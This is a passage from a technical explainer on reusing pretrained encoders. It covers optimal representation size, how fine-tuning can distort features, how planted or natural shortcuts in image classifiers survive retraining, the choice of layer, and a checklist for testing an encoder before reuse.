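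The polymers showed the same pattern. With 100 labels for *k*\*, the average error was 4.1% after fine-tuning and 10.6% after training from random weights. With 80,000 labels, it was 0.27% after fine-tuning and 0.18% after training from random weights. A gap in a pretrained encoder therefore matters most to users with little data of their own, who also gain the most from using one.

When labels are scarce, though, a smaller representation can be an advantage. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, analysed a simplified model in which pretraining finds the directions along which unlabelled data vary most, and a linear regression then learns the new task from some of those directions. Dropping directions can remove information that the task needs, but it also leaves the regression fewer ways to fit noise. With unlimited unlabelled data, trimming the representation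 slightly makes predictions worse only if the number of labels *n* satisfies

n > p × [1 + 1 / (S(1 − r²))]

Here *p* is the number of input dimensions, *S* is the strength of the label signal relative to the noise, and *r*, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the task aligns with the strongest direction in the pretraining data. With 1,000 dimensions and *S* = 4, the threshold is 1,250 labels if the task is unrelated to that direction and 2,000 if *r*² is 0.75. Some trimming helps when the number of labels is somewhat below the threshold.

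Tests on Pythia language models partly agreed with the theory. With 2,000 labelled sentences for a sentiment task, probes on models with longer pretraining did best using fewer directions, while with larger datasets they did best using nearly all of them. With only about 100 sentences, probes again did best using many directions, which Njaradi and colleagues attribute to a weak match between the task and the main directions. An encoder that has lost features is therefore not always worse for a small dataset, since the task may not need those features.

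### Fine-tuning that damages good features

Fine-tuning can also damage features that were already good. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) found that a fine-tuned model can be less accurate than a linear head trained on the frozen encoder when the test data differ greatly from the new training data. The paper proves this for test inputs that vary in directions absent from the new training data, provided the pretrained features are good.

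A two-number example shows how the damage occurs. Let an encoder compute one feature from two inputs, and let the head multiply it by *v*:

prediction = v(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂)

Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has set a₁ and a₂ to 1, but x₂ is always zero in the new training data. If the user freezes the encoder, the head learns v = 1 and the predictions are right for every input.

Now suppose the user fine-tunes everything with small steps on squared error, starting from v = 0. The head and a₁ grow together, and v² − a₁² stays at its starting value of −1. Training ends when va₁ = 1, where a₁ ≈ 1.27, v ≈ 0.79 and the network fits the training data perfectly. No training example changes a₂, so it stays at 1, and the network's output for an input that varies only in x₂ is 21% too small.

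The paper's remedy is to train the head alone first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the head then starts fine-tuning at v = 1, where the loss is already zero, so the weights don't change. In the paper's experiments, this order gave better accuracy on both familiar and shifted data than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Long fine-tuning on a small dataset can do damage even without such a shift. In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Le Lain, Cessateur and Lefèvre (2026) trained an encoder to fill in hidden parts of 223,000 unlabelled spectra of the northern lights. An expert had labelled 811 other spectra for seven signatures, such as light from incoming protons. The table gives the mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

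| Encoder | Training on the labelled spectra | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Head only | 0.870 |
| Pretrained | Whole network, 15 passes | 0.870 |
| Pretrained | Whole network, 100 passes | 0.839 |
| Random weights | Whole network, 15 passes | 0.840 |
| Random weights | Head only | 0.732 |

After 100 passes of fine-tuning, the pretrained network did no better than one trained from random weights for 15. Le Lain and colleagues conclude that long fine-tuning overwrites the pretrained representation. But overfitting could also lower the score without erasing features, and some benefit of pretraining seems to have survived on another measure, the area under the ROC curve, where the network scored 0.890, compared with 0.856 for one trained from random weights for as long.

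### Shortcuts that survive retraining

New training data leave some directions untouched, which preserves bad habits as well as good features. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, show this with a linear classifier. For one example *x* with label *y* (0 or 1) and predicted probability *p*, the gradient of the logistic loss is

(p − y)x

Every update is a multiple of some training example. If the classifier has learned to respond to a yellow square and no new example contains anything like one, no update can change that response.

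Salman and colleagues created such a shortcut in ImageNet by adding a yellow square to some dog photographs. They trained ResNet-18 encoders on these images and adapted them to other datasets that had no yellow squares. They then added the square to test images that a network had classified correctly and counted how often its answer became wrong. A square can also cause errors by covering part of the picture, so they compared the results with those of encoders trained on unaltered ImageNet.

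The planted shortcut carried over to a range of new tasks. It was strongest when the encoder was frozen and weaker, but still present, when the whole network was fine-tuned. A few marked images in the original data were enough for the shortcut to transfer. Adding more made the original network more sensitive to the square but had no clear effect on the adapted networks.

Putting the square on random images from every new class gave the model examples that contradicted the shortcut. This corrected the bias after full fine-tuning, but some of it remained when the encoder was frozen.

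More natural shortcuts behaved similarly. In one experiment, the encoder trained on photographs in which people appeared with every dog and with no cats. Salman and colleagues then adapted the network to photographs of cats and dogs without people. Even after full fine-tuning, adding people to the test photographs strongly affected its predictions. In another experiment, the encoder learned to classify age from a set of faces in which most men were old and most women were young. A new head trained on the frozen encoder with equal numbers of old and young men and women still tended to classify men as old and women as young.

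That result can be reconciled with Kirichenko and colleagues' success in retraining heads on balanced data. They measured accuracy on the worst group, which can rise a great deal while the model still relies somewhat on the shortcut. A head also cannot fully separate two features if the encoder mixes them, which Le and colleagues suspected had happened in their skin-lesion model.

Ordinary ImageNet encoders also carry shortcuts that nobody planted. A yellow disc makes them more likely to predict "tennis ball", and a pattern of crossed wires makes them more likely to predict "chainlink fence". Salman and colleagues adapted ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10, which contains neither class. The adapted networks still changed their predictions when a disc or wire pattern covered part of the image, whether or not the encoder had been frozen, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. Testing on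 images from the new task would not reveal this problem, because few of them would contain such patterns.

### Choice of layer

Later layers usually depend most on the original task. Kornblith and colleagues found that their nine losses produced similar representations through the first two thirds of the network and different ones only after that. Fine-tuning changes those late layers a lot, which helps explain why it removed most of the differences between losses. A user who has to freeze the encoder can try taking features from an earlier layer.

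The best layer depends on which information the new task requires. In the polymer encoder, probes recovered the correlations between blocks best from the third and fourth of five layers, and *k*\* and (χN)\* best from the last. The theory derives both numbers from those correlations, so the layers roughly follow the order of the calculation.

Late layers can be a poor starting point even for fine-tuning, and even when the encoder was trained without labels. Yue and colleagues varied how many of the self-supervised encoder's five stages they copied into a new network, and started the rest from random weights. Copying all five stages worked best for labeling ground, wood and leaf. Copying the first three gave the best final accuracy for identifying species, and copying the first two did for separating individual trees. They suggest that the later stages represent what trees have in common and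 lose some of the fine detail that distinguishes one tree from another.

### Number and variety of labels

Training on more classes can lead an encoder to keep more features. Zhang and Bottou's results with weight decay are consistent with this. Weight decay lowered the probe's accuracy by 20.5 points when the encoder trained on 10 classes and the probe had to name 100, but by only 3 points when the encoder trained on 100 classes and the probe had to name 10. The second probe also had an easier task, so the number of training classes may not explain the whole difference.

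Kornblith and colleagues suggest that larger datasets with richer labels could reduce the conflict between accuracy on the original task and transfer to a new one. They did not test this, and they note that such datasets are also more likely to include the new task's classes. This overlap existed for the large ConvNeXt that needed no training on Waterbirds. The deciding factor is whether some label depends on the feature, which a long list of labels makes more likely but does not guarantee.

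The same reasoning applies to choosing between encoders trained on labels, captions or images alone. A caption can mention far more than a class label, but caption-trained encoders carried the strongest camera traces in Ramos and colleagues' tests. Heads on SigLIP2 (2025) had the same trouble with Waterbirds backgrounds as heads on the older CLIP. These results don't show which of the leading encoders of 2026 transfer best in general, and the networks studied by Kornblith and colleagues and by Zhang and Bottou are much older and smaller.

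An encoder's subject matter can also be a misleading guide to how well it transfers. Le Lain and colleagues tested three outside encoders, all frozen, on their spectra. The one trained on visible light from galaxies scored 0.844, and the one trained on general time series scored 0.824. The one trained on infrared light from stars scored 0.789, below the 0.816 of an untrained network. The team's own encoder scored 0.863. They attribute the ranking to the range of wavelengths each model was trained on, but the three outside models also differ in design, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

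### Checking an encoder before reuse

These results suggest a short procedure for a user with a new task and an encoder that someone else trained.

1. List the features that the new task needs and the shortcuts that the new data might contain. Compare the list with the labels, captions or augmentations used to train the encoder.
2. Collect a small set of examples in which each needed feature varies independently of the likely shortcuts, and keep part of it for the final test.
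3. Probe several layers for the needed features. Compare the scores with chance, with an untrained copy of the network and with at least one other encoder. If a linear probe fails, try a small nonlinear one.
4. If a probe finds the feature, freeze the encoder and fit a new head on balanced examples. If no probe does, try another encoder, join two, or fine-tune.
5. When fine-tuning, fit the head first, include examples that contradict the shortcut, and save copies of the network along the way. Keep the frozen encoder and a network trained from random weights as comparisons, using the same labels for all three.
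6. Test the finished classifier on each group separately. Then change or add the suspected shortcuts in the test examples, including ones that never occur in the new training data, and count how often the answers change.
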